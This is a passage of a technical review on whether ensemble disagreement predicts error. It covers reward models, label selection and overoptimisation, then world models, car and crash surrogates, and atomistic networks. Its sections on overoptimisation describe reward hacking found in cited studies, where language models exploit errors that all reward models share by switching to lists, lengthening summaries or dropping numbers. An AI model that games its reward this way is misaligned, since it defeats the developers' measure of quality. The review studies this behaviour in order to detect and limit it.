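The bound error doesn't penalise wide bounds, and this construction tends to make them wide. The three members from the background section score two responses as (2, 1), (5, 4) and (−1, −2), so they all give A a probability of 73%. But their scores for each response have a standard deviation of 3, so with β = 2 the bounds on the score gap are 1 − 12 and 1 + 12, which correspond to probabilities of nearly 0% and nearly 100%. The penalty that centres the scores removes most constant offsets, but any remaining shift common to both scores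 still widens the bounds.

A second group of measures counts a prediction as confident when the two responses' intervals do not overlap, which means that

|r(A) − r(B)| > β × (u(A) + u(B)).

The appendix uses this to define a score, RS₀, that comes closest to testing whether disagreement is informative. RS₀ is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of incorrect predictions that are confident. Higher accuracy alone does not raise the score. A method that is confident on 40% of its correct predictions and 20% of its incorrect ones scores 0.2 whether it is right 60% or 90% of the time.

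However, an ensemble can get a high RS₀ even if its disagreement is the same on every comparison. Suppose the right-hand side of the inequality is always 2, and the score gap is 3 on 100 comparisons and 1 on another 100. If the predictions are calibrated, about 95 of the first group and 73 of the second are correct. Only the first group counts as confident, so 95 of the 168 correct predictions are confident (57%), compared with 5 of the 32 incorrect ones (16%). RS₀ is 0.41, and all of it comes from the score gap.

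The main results use a variant, RS₀.₂, which also gives some weight to accuracy. If T and F are the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, and CT and CF are the confident ones among them, then

RS₀.₂ = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

A reward model with no uncertainty estimate has zero-width intervals, so all its predictions count as confident. It scores 0.40 if it is right 80% of the time and 0.62 if it is right 90% of the time. According to the appendix, the starting models with previous reward training were more accurate, so some of their advantage may have come from accuracy alone.

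Repeating the RS₀ calculation among comparisons with similar score gaps would remove most of this problem. *RewardUQ* does not do this, nor does it report how uncertainty correlates with error. It confirms the 2022 calibration finding for newer models but leaves open whether their disagreement only weakly predicts their errors.

### Ten heads on one frozen network

Large disagreement is easy to produce, even among ensemble members that share almost all their weights. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained a complete reward model from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the language model, added nine linear heads to the original one, and trained only the ten heads, which have 20,480 weights in total, for another half a pass through the data.

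On four RewardBench categories, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred response ranged from about 3 to 14. The variance of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses was also substantial, so they conclude that the heads differ by more than constant offsets. That conclusion is less safe for reasoning prompts, where their 2024 paper, which seems to describe the same ensemble, found almost no disagreement about score gaps.

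They attribute the disagreement to limited data and to randomness in training. But nine of the heads started from random weights and had a short training run with a low learning rate, so some of their disagreement may be left over from initialisation, as in Young's linear models. The tenth head had already been through the full training run, so the ten are not strictly interchangeable.

The study did not compare the heads' disagreement with their errors. It showed that members with a shared network can disagree, but Gleave and Irving's correlation concerned which inputs the members disagree on, not how much they disagree overall.

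### Other comparisons with error

Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained three 8-billion-parameter reward models on ratings of individual responses for qualities such as helpfulness and coherence. Ratings fix the constant that comparisons leave arbitrary, so the models' raw scores can be compared directly. They measured epistemic uncertainty as the largest difference between any two models' scores and found that scores with low uncertainty were far more reliable.

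Each of their members also predicts its own noise variance. A single member's estimate also identified unreliable scores, so the benefit of adding disagreement is unclear from this result. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that the two kinds of uncertainty complement each other when choosing which reasoning steps to label.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) avoids ensembles, partly because of the arbitrary constant. It uses a single network that reads both responses and outputs the score gap directly. A separate uncertainty value increases with the pair's distance from the training data in the network's internal representation. This value was higher on two unfamiliar benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench, than on data like the training set.

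On both benchmarks, the network was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty, with p-values below 10⁻²⁹ and 10⁻¹³⁶. P-values this small rule out chance but don't imply a strong relationship. With RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, a rank correlation of about −0.2 between uncertainty and correctness is enough to give a p-value near 10⁻²⁹. A correlation of that size may still be respectable, because the correctness of a single prediction is a very noisy measure of model error. The results show that a signal based on distance can rank a reward model's mistakes better than chance on unfamiliar data, using one model instead of many.

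Afrin and Shihab measured how much the errors of existing reward models overlap. They used a separate reward model's scores as the standard of quality and found that a panel of four judges was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56 between the judges' errors.

The panel's figure of 1.5 is close to that of an ideal four-member ensemble, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 and which is therefore worth 1.6 independent members. Noise in the reference scores also counts as shared error, so the true overlap may be smaller than the measured one. On this evidence, the panel's disagreement was close to the right size on average. However, the calculation pools all the responses, so it could give the same 1.5 even if the judges disagreed most about the responses they scored most accurately.

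## Using disagreement to choose labels and to restrain optimisation

A weak disagreement signal does little harm when developers use it to choose which cases to label. Even if disagreement is unrelated to error, choosing the cases with the most disagreement is much like choosing at random, and the model still learns something from the labels. A weak signal is more harmful in optimisation, where a system searches for responses that score well. If an error causes no disagreement, a penalty on disagreement doesn't lower the response's score, and the system learns to exploit the error.

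### Choosing labels in games and simulated robots

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. They used three reward models and drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed. They then requested comparisons for the pairs on which the models' predictions had the highest variance. The baseline used the same ensemble but chose pairs at random.

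The rule helped in about three quarters of the tasks by Gleave and Irving's count, but Christiano and colleagues called it a crude approximation and reported that it made performance worse in some tasks. Label noise can't explain the failures, because these tests used artificial labels that followed the task's true reward exactly. The rule selects pairs on which the models differ, whether or not the answer would change what the agent does. Christiano and colleagues suggested choosing queries by the expected value of the information instead.

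Later work on simulated control was more favourable to this kind of rule. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopted it because it had reliably produced the best-performing agents in an earlier comparison of selection methods.

### Choosing labels for language models

Gleave and Irving found no benefit from using disagreement to choose which summaries to label. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) found a large benefit in a different setting. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 100 responses and a selection rule picked two for comparison. A reward model built on a much larger language model replaced the human rater. The ensemble had ten small output heads on a frozen language model, with a penalty that kept each head near its random starting point.

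They compared four rules:

- passive choice, which takes two responses at random;
- Boltzmann choice, which favours responses that a single reward model scores highly;
- infomax, which takes the pair whose predicted preference varies most across the heads;
- double Thompson sampling, which draws two heads at random and compares their favourite responses.

They then used each reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to new prompts and measured how often the simulated rater preferred that response to an ordinary one. Double Thompson sampling did as well with about 3,000 labels as passive choice did with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind.

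For example, suppose an ensemble has two heads. The first scores responses A, B, C and D as 3, 2, 0 and −4, and the second scores them as 2, 3, −4 and 0. The heads disagree most about C and D, with the first giving C a 98% chance of beating D and the second giving it 2%, so infomax selects that pair for labelling. But both heads score C and D below A and B, so the label wouldn't help identify the best response. Double Thompson sampling can only select A and B here, because each head scores one of them highest.

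So disagreement alone did not produce the tenfold saving, but it did contribute. Boltzmann choice also favoured good responses, but it did not use disagreement and needed many more labels. It used one network instead of ten, but averaging probably does not explain the gap, because the two kinds of reward model predicted single labels about equally well. The ensemble was much better at predicting several labels jointly, as one would expect if its disagreement were informative.

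Label noise did not prevent the gain either. Two simulated raters gave the same answer only 62% of the time on average, so the average label noise, q(1 − q), was 0.19 out of a maximum of 0.25. The outcomes more likely differed because the goals did. Gleave and Irving measured accuracy over a whole test set, while Dwaracherla and colleagues only needed the reward model to recognise the best responses, which get few labels under passive choice.

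Choosing by disagreement alone can also produce redundant labels. If the members disagree about one summary of a court ruling, they probably disagree about the next twenty, and labelling the first may settle most of the others. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo et al., 2024) therefore adds a term to the selection rule that favours comparisons that make the set of labelled prompts more varied, as measured in the language model's internal representation. This rule needed substantially fewer labels and outperformed earlier Bayesian selection rules, and the paper found the variety term crucial for avoiding redundant choices. The gain therefore comes from combining disagreement with variety, and it depends on how well the language model represents the prompts.

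The clearest case for disagreement comes from process reward models, which judge each step of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* uses an ensemble of output heads on a shared network. It selects a solution for a larger reasoning model to label if, at any step up to the first predicted mistake, either the average prediction is less than 95% confident or the standard deviation across heads exceeds 0.005.

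With 100,000 solutions available, training on the half this rule chose to label matched the accuracy of training on all of them. With the same number of labels, the rule beat random selection by 3.3%. The thresholds came from a grid search, so the best result may be overstated, but most of the other settings also beat random selection.

Disagreement contributed to this gain, since selecting by both confidence and disagreement worked better than selecting by either alone. When the researchers selected by disagreement alone, accuracy kept improving as they added heads, up to about 32, which fits the earlier point that a variance from few members is noisy. The threshold of 0.005 is tiny as a probability, but selection depends only on how the labels rank.

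This approach also suits mathematics better than preferences. A step in a solution is usually either right or wrong, so a prediction near 50% mostly reflects what the model hasn't learned. When the model compares two similar summaries, 50% may be the correct prediction.

Afrin and Shihab tested selecting prompts by reward-model disagreement when training a language model directly on preferences. They trained one version on the prompts where the reward models disagreed most and another on random prompts. Over three training seeds, the model trained on high-disagreement prompts scored higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the test is too small to show either a benefit or its absence. The average of the reward models supplied the labels, so errors they all shared went into the training data whichever prompts were selected.

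### Three ways to combine reward scores

In optimisation, developers need one score per response, and they can combine the members' scores r₁, …, r_M in several ways. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three:

- the mean, r̄;
- the worst member, min(r₁, …, r_M);
- the variance-penalised mean, r̄ − λ × variance of the members' scores.

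The mean does not use disagreement. The worst-member score protects against a response that only some members overrate, because one member that does not overrate it is enough to keep the score down. The variance penalty, whose strength depends on the constant λ, has a similar effect.

The table applies the rules to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Worst member | Variance-penalised |
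|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Overrated by one member | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Overrated by all members | 0 | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

Between the first two responses, the mean picks the worse one and both cautious rules pick the better one. If the third response is available, all three rules pick it, although it is the worst of the three. Raising λ wouldn't help, because the members disagree about the third response no more than about the sound one.

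A penalty can also fail because disagreement is too uniform. If disagreement is the same on every response, the penalty subtracts the same amount from each score and leaves the order of the responses unchanged.

Lou and colleagues discard uncertain scores instead of lowering them. Language models trained on the remaining scores were better than those trained on all scores, but these runs used single reward models that predict their own noise variance, so the result doesn't show what disagreement would add. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) makes disagreement the objective of a game between two language models. One model writes a response to compare with the other's, and training steers the other away from responses on which the ensemble is easy to exploit. This still depends on the ensemble's members disagreeing about the flaw in such a response.

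### Results with random label noise

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a setting where they could measure the harm from over-optimisation. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward and labelled pairs of responses with it. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on those labels. In a second condition, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between human raters.

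They then optimised a language model against each combined score, separately using reinforcement learning and best-of-K selection, which generates K responses and keeps the one with the highest score. K was as large as 12,500. Overoptimisation occurs when the ensemble's score keeps rising while the true reward falls.

For best-of-K selection, all three rules improved the final true reward over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Selecting by the worst-member or variance-penalised score did not lead to overoptimisation in either condition, but selecting by the mean score did when the labels were noisy.

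In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the starting model prevented it without a noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, preventing it required a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance significantly.

Disagreement itself seems to have helped here. With noisy labels, the variance across members rose about 2.5-fold during reinforcement learning on the mean, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. Without the penalty, the language model moved towards responses that some members overrated, and the penalty discouraged this.

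The five members all came from one pretrained model and saw the same data, so shared pretraining does not make disagreement useless. But random flips are a favourable kind of noise for an ensemble. With 25% of labels flipped, the better response is still preferred in 75% of them, so the flips don't give the members a consistent wrong preference, whereas a bias shared by human raters would. The variance between members started much higher with noisy labels, which suggests that much of the error from the flips differed from member to member.

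### Results with different pretraining seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They compared ensembles of five reward models that differed in their pretraining seed with ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The individual models were almost equally accurate on familiar data but diverged after optimisation, especially when they came from different pretraining runs.

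One experiment tested whether models with the same pretraining share errors. A reward model picked the best of several responses, and other reward models then scored that response. Models with the same pretraining as the first scored it higher than models with different pretraining. The gap remained as the models grew.

Varying the pretraining seed also made ensembles more useful. For summaries of Reddit posts, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often a larger reward model preferred the selected summary to one from the starting model. With the largest ensemble members, which had 3 billion parameters, the results were:

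| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five models with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five models with different pretraining | 90% |

The ensemble with shared pretraining gained 2 percentage points over a single model, and varying the pretraining seed added another 2.7. A separate language model, used as a judge, also rated the ensembles above single models. In its ratings, varying the pretraining seed gave a significant advantage on Reddit summaries but not on a set of conversations with an assistant. When the training task was to write summaries factually consistent with a news article, the two kinds of ensemble performed almost equally.

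Reward hacking, in which a language model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors, still occurred with every kind of ensemble. About 8% of the responses in the assistant data used a list format, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds, about half of the model's responses did. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. Models trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. In each case, the ensemble's members rewarded the same change.

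These results support part of Gleave and Irving's explanation for weak disagreement. Shared pretraining makes reward models more alike and leads them to overrate some of the same responses. But Eisenstein and colleagues did not measure whether disagreement ranks errors better when pretraining differs, and the added disagreement could still fall on cases the ensemble gets right. Shared pretraining also can't be the only cause of shared error, since the hacks persisted when the pretraining seed changed. The pretraining runs still used the same architecture and text collection, and all the members learned from the same human preferences.

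### Why selection favours shared errors

Suppose a language model writes K responses of equal quality and an ensemble picks the one with the highest mean score. The ensemble will pick the response it overrates most, and that error tends to grow as K increases.

Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on this effect. Let z₁, …, z_K be the errors of the mean score on the K candidates, and assume that for every number t,

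E[exp(t × z_k)] ≤ exp(t²v / 2).

A normal error with mean zero and variance v satisfies this condition exactly. In general, v limits how widely the error of the mean score can vary. Since exp(t × max z) can't exceed the sum of exp(t × z_k) over the candidates, it follows for any positive t that

E[max z] ≤ (log K) / t + t × v / 2.

The right side is smallest when t = √(2 log K / v), which gives

E[max z] ≤ √(2v log K).

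The winner's error can't exceed the largest error, so a bound on the largest error also limits how far the ensemble overstates the winner's quality, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. On average, the winner is worse than the best available candidate by at most twice that bound.

For normal errors, v is the error variance of the average, Var(c) + Var(u) / M, from the section on shared errors. The table gives the bound when each member's error has a variance of 1.

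| Ensemble | v | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 2.15 | 3.03 | 3.72 |
| Five members, independent errors | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| Five members, error correlation 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 3.41 |
| Unlimited members, error correlation 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.92 | 2.71 | 3.32 |

When the correlation is 0.8, an ensemble with unlimited members choosing from 1,000 responses has a higher bound than a single model choosing from 100. Choosing from more responses can therefore easily cancel the protection that extra members provide.

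In the simplest case, disagreement does not reveal that the selected response's score is overstated. If all the errors are normal and equally variable on every response, the members' distances from their mean are independent of the mean's error. Disagreement on the selected response is then no higher, on average, than on the others. With five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, shared error accounts for 0.80 / 0.84, or 95%, of the expected overstatement. Disagreement can rise during optimisation, as it did in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, when the search reaches unusual responses on which member-specific errors are larger.

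### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured the overstatement in the audit where they found four reward models to be worth about 1.5 independent ones. They again used a separate reward model's scores as the reference. Two small language models both wrote 32 responses for each of 200 test prompts.

| Language model | Reward models | Estimated v | Overstatement of the winner | Quality lost |
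|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1 | 2.07 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 4 | 1.28 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Using four reward models instead of one cut the overstatement by 33% and 46%, but the quality lost fell by only 10% and 16%. An ensemble can therefore score its choice more accurately without choosing much better. There was only one group of four, so some of its advantage may come from which models were in it.

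A second audit addressed both that problem and the imperfect measure of quality. It tested every possible group drawn from five reward models on school mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check exactly. With 32 candidate answers per problem, all five models together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The overstatement also fell.

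The audit then compared ways of combining the five scores. Judging from its figures, 44 of the 120 test problems had at least one correct candidate. The mean picked a correct answer on 12 of them, the best single model on 9, and the worst-member and uncertainty-penalised scores on 13 each. These last two, the cautious rules, each gained only one problem over the mean, which is well within the uncertainty of the test. The language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit from either rule.

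### What an ensemble with a shared bias converges to

The same limit applies to reinforcement learning. The standard objective maximises the reward minus λ times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. (This λ is separate from the one in the variance penalty.) The ideal solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r / λ), where r is its reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

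Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat the members as independent draws from all the reward models that a training procedure could produce. They prove that as the number of members n grows, the optimised language model's true reward approaches what it would be if the model were optimised against the average of all those possible reward models, and that the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If every member gives an undeserved bonus to lists, that bonus remains in the average, and the language model converges to the best policy for the biased reward.

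Because of the exponential, even a small bias matters. A shared bonus of b multiplies the odds of a list by exp(b / λ). If 8% of responses are lists before optimisation, and lists are otherwise no better or worse, a bonus of 2.4 × λ raises the share to about half. With weaker restraint (a smaller λ), a smaller bonus has the same effect.

### How averaging helps without a useful warning

An ensemble can still improve optimisation when its disagreement predicts its errors poorly. For example, averaging five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 cuts the error variance from 1 to 0.6, even if their disagreement varies between cases only by chance.

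The experiments with human preferences fit this account. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between ways of combining the scores, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. Penalising disagreement did slightly better only with smaller reward models on Reddit summaries. Using different pretraining seeds already helped when the scores were simply averaged, so the likely reason is that the members shared fewer errors and averaging removed more of them.

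Developers should compare a penalised ensemble with the plain mean of the same members, as well as with a single model, to find out what disagreement contributes. If the penalised score does no better than the mean, the ensemble's gain over a single model comes from averaging, and low disagreement is no reason to trust a high-scoring response. In the noisy-label experiments by Coste and colleagues, however, the penalty prevented overoptimisation that occurred with the mean.

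## Other neural regressors: world models, simulators and molecules

Researchers can rarely measure a reward model's error directly, but networks that predict physical quantities are easier to check. A simulator or quantum-mechanical calculation can give the correct answer for each case without label noise, and researchers can change the conditions to see whether disagreement rises with error.

### A world model on a slippery floor

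A world model is a network that predicts what follows an action. A robot can use one to try out plans before it moves, and several planning methods penalise or reject plans on which an ensemble of world models disagrees. In *Nothing to Disagree About*, published in December 2026, Khan and Šiljak tested this disagreement signal on a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block.

The three predictors in their ensemble shared one frozen image encoder, a pretrained network that converts each camera frame into a large set of numbers called features. Each predictor receives the features of up to three recent frames, the pusher's position and velocity, and the action, and outputs the features of the next frame. It must infer everything about the block from the images. Disagreement is the spread of the three outputs. To measure error in physical units, Khan and Šiljak trained another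 small network to estimate the block's position from the features, then compared its estimate for each prediction with the true position in the simulator.

In familiar conditions, disagreement predicted error well. For predictions one step ahead, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, and it identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. Some of this association arose because both disagreement and error were larger when the block moved further. With that distance held fixed, the correlation was still 0.41.

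These figures are high for a three-member ensemble, because the variance of three predictions is normally a very noisy measure. Much of the noise probably averages out here because each member outputs nearly 100,000 numbers per frame.

A planner has to look further ahead, so it feeds each prediction back in as the next input. By the fifteenth step, the rank correlation between disagreement and error had fallen to 0.22. Pooling all the steps would have hidden this decline, because both grow with the number of steps. In the pooled data, the step number alone ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

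Khan and Šiljak then changed the simulated world partway through 200 runs and compared each with an otherwise identical run without the change. The predictors used three real frames to predict one step ahead, so their input included the effects of a change once those effects appeared in the frames.

| Change | Physical error, relative to the unchanged run | Disagreement, relative to the unchanged run |
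|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove to the block | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | No physical change | 1.13 |

The shove figures come from the step when the shove happened, before it could appear in any predictor's input. But two steps later, with the displaced block in view, disagreement had fallen to 0.74 times its level in the unchanged run. The lighting change, which did not alter the physics, raised disagreement the most.

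On the slippery floor, the block also moved almost twice as far per step. In familiar conditions, more motion went with more disagreement, which makes the fall to 0.77 even more surprising. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs would have gone off in only 2% of the slippery ones.

### Why the predictors missed the change

Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier on the same three-frame inputs to test one possible explanation, that the frozen encoder discards evidence of whether the floor is slippery. The classifier distinguished slippery floors from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.77, so the features did contain usable evidence.

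They next tested whether the predictors used it by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed every sign of motion from the images. On the slippery floor, the block typically slid 46 pixels across the three original frames, more than a third of its width. Yet removing that motion changed the prediction error by less than 3%. Replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different run raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore used what the earlier frames showed but did not use the block's motion between them, which is what shows that the floor is slippery.

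Their training did little to teach them this. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action almost determine the next frame. Friction was also the same throughout the training data.

This is why Khan and Šiljak expect that more diverse members would not help. Different starting weights can make members extrapolate differently from the information they use, but if no member uses the block's motion, they all make the same error on a slippery floor, and that error causes no disagreement. The argument is persuasive for members trained on these data, but Khan and Šiljak did not test it by training a more diverse ensemble. They think that training with several levels of friction would probably fix this case, but that the same problem would return with anything else the training data held constant.

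Comparing each prediction with the frame that arrived worked better. That mismatch doubled on the slippery floor. However, a robot can compute it only after acting, so it can't replace an advance warning.

The study covers one task, and the three ensemble members were trained for only about 5% as many steps as the publicly released model they copied. But undertraining can't explain the main finding, because the released model also failed to account for the block's motion.

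### Familiar and random actions

Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found a similar contrast by changing the actions instead of the physics. The ensemble again used a frozen image encoder, with five predictors, and the task was to control a simulated running robot. Disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with error when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080) when the actions were random. In a finer test, disagreement ranked errors less accurately as either the starting situation or the actions moved away from the training conditions.

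One possible remedy is to combine disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. Vakalis weighted the two equally, which improved the rank correlation for these predictors by 0.024 but worsened the ranking for two other kinds of world model.

| World model | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 |

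The losses are small but statistically clear. Distance may still help in a particular system, but developers would need to test it there.

The correlations of 0.678 and 0.027 concern error in the predicted features, not in the robot's physical state. They probably overstate how well disagreement predicts physical error, since Khan and Šiljak found that it ranked feature error far better than physical error. Both world-model studies tested only how well disagreement ranked errors, not whether its size matched the size of the errors.

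### Car aerodynamics and crash tests

Engineers use networks called surrogates to replace slow physical simulations in computer-aided engineering (CAE). In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) tested calibration and ranking separately. Their ensemble of five networks predicted the air pressure and friction at each point on a car's surface from the car's shape. All the training cars were fastbacks, which have a sloping rear. The test cars included new fastbacks, notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and estates.

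The raw disagreement was much too small, so the 95% intervals contained the true value only 68% of the time on new fastbacks. Tangsali and colleagues used a separate set of fastbacks to fit one multiplier for each predicted quantity, between 2.6 and 3.4. Coverage then rose to 95% on the test fastbacks and stayed there on the other two body styles. The rank correlation between disagreement and error across the points on a car was about 0.55 for all three styles.

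Even on unfamiliar cars, the intervals were calibrated and disagreement ranked the errors moderately well. But the overall coverage doesn't reveal that pressure error rose by 35% from fastbacks to estates, while disagreement rose by only 11%. A multiplier fitted on fastbacks can't correct this, because it enlarges the disagreement on both body styles by the same factor. Coverage probably stayed at 95% because it also averages over three components of friction, whose errors grew much less.

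Disagreement was more useful for recognising an unfamiliar car. It separated estates from fastbacks with an AUROC of 0.88, but barely separated notchbacks from fastbacks (0.56). For drag, the number a designer usually wants, the relationship between uncertainty and error was too inconsistent to rank the methods. Tangsali and colleagues point out that if every drag prediction is off by the same amount, no uncertainty score can rank that part of the error.

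A second experiment, on car crashes, used random dropout patterns as ensemble members. After rescaling, the 95% intervals for how far parts of the cabin moved contained the true value 98% of the time. In two of the seven test crashes, the car's structure rebounded strongly. Errors in those two were 1.77 times those in the other five, but the raw disagreement was only 0.89 times as large. Both designs were within the range covered by the training data, so disagreement can fail to identify difficult cases even when the inputs are familiar. Seven crashes are too few to say how often this happens.

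### What one training set leaves out

A neural operator is a surrogate model that maps one function to another, such as the forces on a system to the system's response. In *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained about 46,000 neural operators to separate the effect of the random starting weights from that of the training data.

In one experiment, they drew 50 training sets from the same source and trained 15 networks of each design on every set, with different starting weights. They treated the 15 networks trained on one set as an ensemble and used their known errors to estimate a limit that 80% of all the networks, across all 50 sets, would stay below. For the average error over many test functions, most of these estimates were within 10% of the correct limit when the training outputs were finely sampled. For individual test functions,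 they were often further off:

| Network design | Test functions with an estimate off by more than 10% |
|---|---|
| DeepONet | 65% |
| DeepONet with a polynomial component | 65% |
| Kernel neural operator | 45% |
| Fourier neural operator | 11% |

On a second problem, a differential equation in two dimensions, the estimates for individual functions were generally better.

Yen and colleagues did not test whether disagreement ranks errors, and their estimates used the true answers, which aren't available in deployment. But their experiment does show a limit of varying only the seed. Networks trained on one dataset share the errors that dataset causes in a particular case. Over many cases, these differences between datasets largely cancel, so the ensemble can give a good estimate of its overall accuracy but poor estimates for individual predictions. The starting weights often accounted for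 most of the variation in overall error, as they did for uncertainty in Jain and Bates's experiments, but that evidently doesn't mean they account for most of the uncertainty about a single case.

### Energies and forces between atoms

Chemists train networks to predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces between them, which is much faster than solving the quantum-mechanical equations. In 2022, Kahle and Zipoli showed that ensemble disagreement reflected errors on unfamiliar arrangements much better for some atoms and network designs than for others. More recent studies have measured both calibration and how well disagreement ranks errors.

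In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained ensembles of ten networks to predict molecular energies. Each network also predicted its own error variance. Some ensembles trained only on 5,000 highly accurate calculations. In others, each member trained first on 50,000 calculations that required less compute and then on the accurate ones.

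On arrangements with higher energies than any in training, the ensembles' total uncertainty (predicted variance plus disagreement) ranked the errors better than it had on familiar energies. But its calibration error rose about fourfold without pretraining and sevenfold with it, because the errors grew much more than the uncertainty did. A correction fitted on familiar energies did not fix this. On entirely new molecules, ranking also improved, but calibration hardly changed.

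Krogh and Vedelsby's identity shows which part of the uncertainty was at fault. For one case, let A be the average variance that the members predict, D their disagreement and m their mean squared error. The ensemble's squared error is m − D, and its total uncertainty is A + D. The difference is

(A + D) − (m − D) = (A − m) + 2D.

If each member predicted its own squared error correctly, A would equal m and the total would be too large by 2D. The total is too small only if A is more than 2D below m. For example, if m is 5 and D is 1, the ensemble's squared error is 4. The total is 6 when A is 5, but only 3 when A is 2. Tolloso and colleagues therefore attribute the overconfidence to the predicted variances, which appear to have shrunk along with the errors on the training data while errors on new data stayed large.

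Pretraining also improved how well disagreement alone ranked errors. Disagreement ranked them less well than the predicted variance on all four test sets without pretraining, but at least as well on three of the four with it. Each member had its own pretraining run, as Gleave and Irving recommended for reward models. The study had no ensembles with shared pretraining, so it can't show whether the separate runs caused the improvement.

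The uncertainty was still useful for choosing which arrangements to label. Adding the 500 most uncertain high-energy arrangements to the training data reduced error more than adding 500 random ones. For the pretrained ensembles, whose uncertainties were far too small, the advantage was modest, at about 2.4 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, compared with an error of about 59 before the new labels.

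Further from the training data, disagreement can fail altogether as a guide to error. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, built ensembles of 100 networks for carbon in four ways. On atomic arrangements similar to the training data, the bootstrap ensemble's disagreement correlated most strongly with error but was often too small, especially for forces. The dropout ensemble's disagreement correlated less strongly with error but was closer to the right size or too large.

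They then stretched and compressed diamond, graphite and graphene in small steps. As the crystals left the range of the training data, disagreement rose at first, though more slowly than error. Further out, disagreement often levelled off or fell while error kept growing. Moderate disagreement could therefore come from either a crystal slightly outside the training range or an extremely distorted one.

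Kurniawan and colleagues suspected the networks' activation function, which levels off for large inputs and could make all ensemble members insensitive in the same way. This can't be the whole explanation, because the function had also levelled off for ordinary crystals. A network with a different design was also overconfident, and its disagreement sometimes levelled off.

The most favourable result comes from *Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (2025), which combined models that differ in more than their seeds. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the error in predicted forces and was close to the right size without rescaling. The confidence score of one model, Orb, also reached 0.87, but the ensemble was better at finding the worst cases, roughly the most difficult 10%.

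Even in a very diverse ensemble, members can share errors that come from their training labels. Quantum-mechanical calculations, for example, use approximations, and *Errors that matter* (2026) notes that these are often the main reason predictions differ from experiments. Disagreement among members trained on one kind of calculation can't reveal that error, just as a reward-model ensemble can't reveal a bias that all its raters share. To address this, the study trained members on several kinds of calculation and calibrated the ensemble against laboratory measurements.

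### Molecular properties and drug responses

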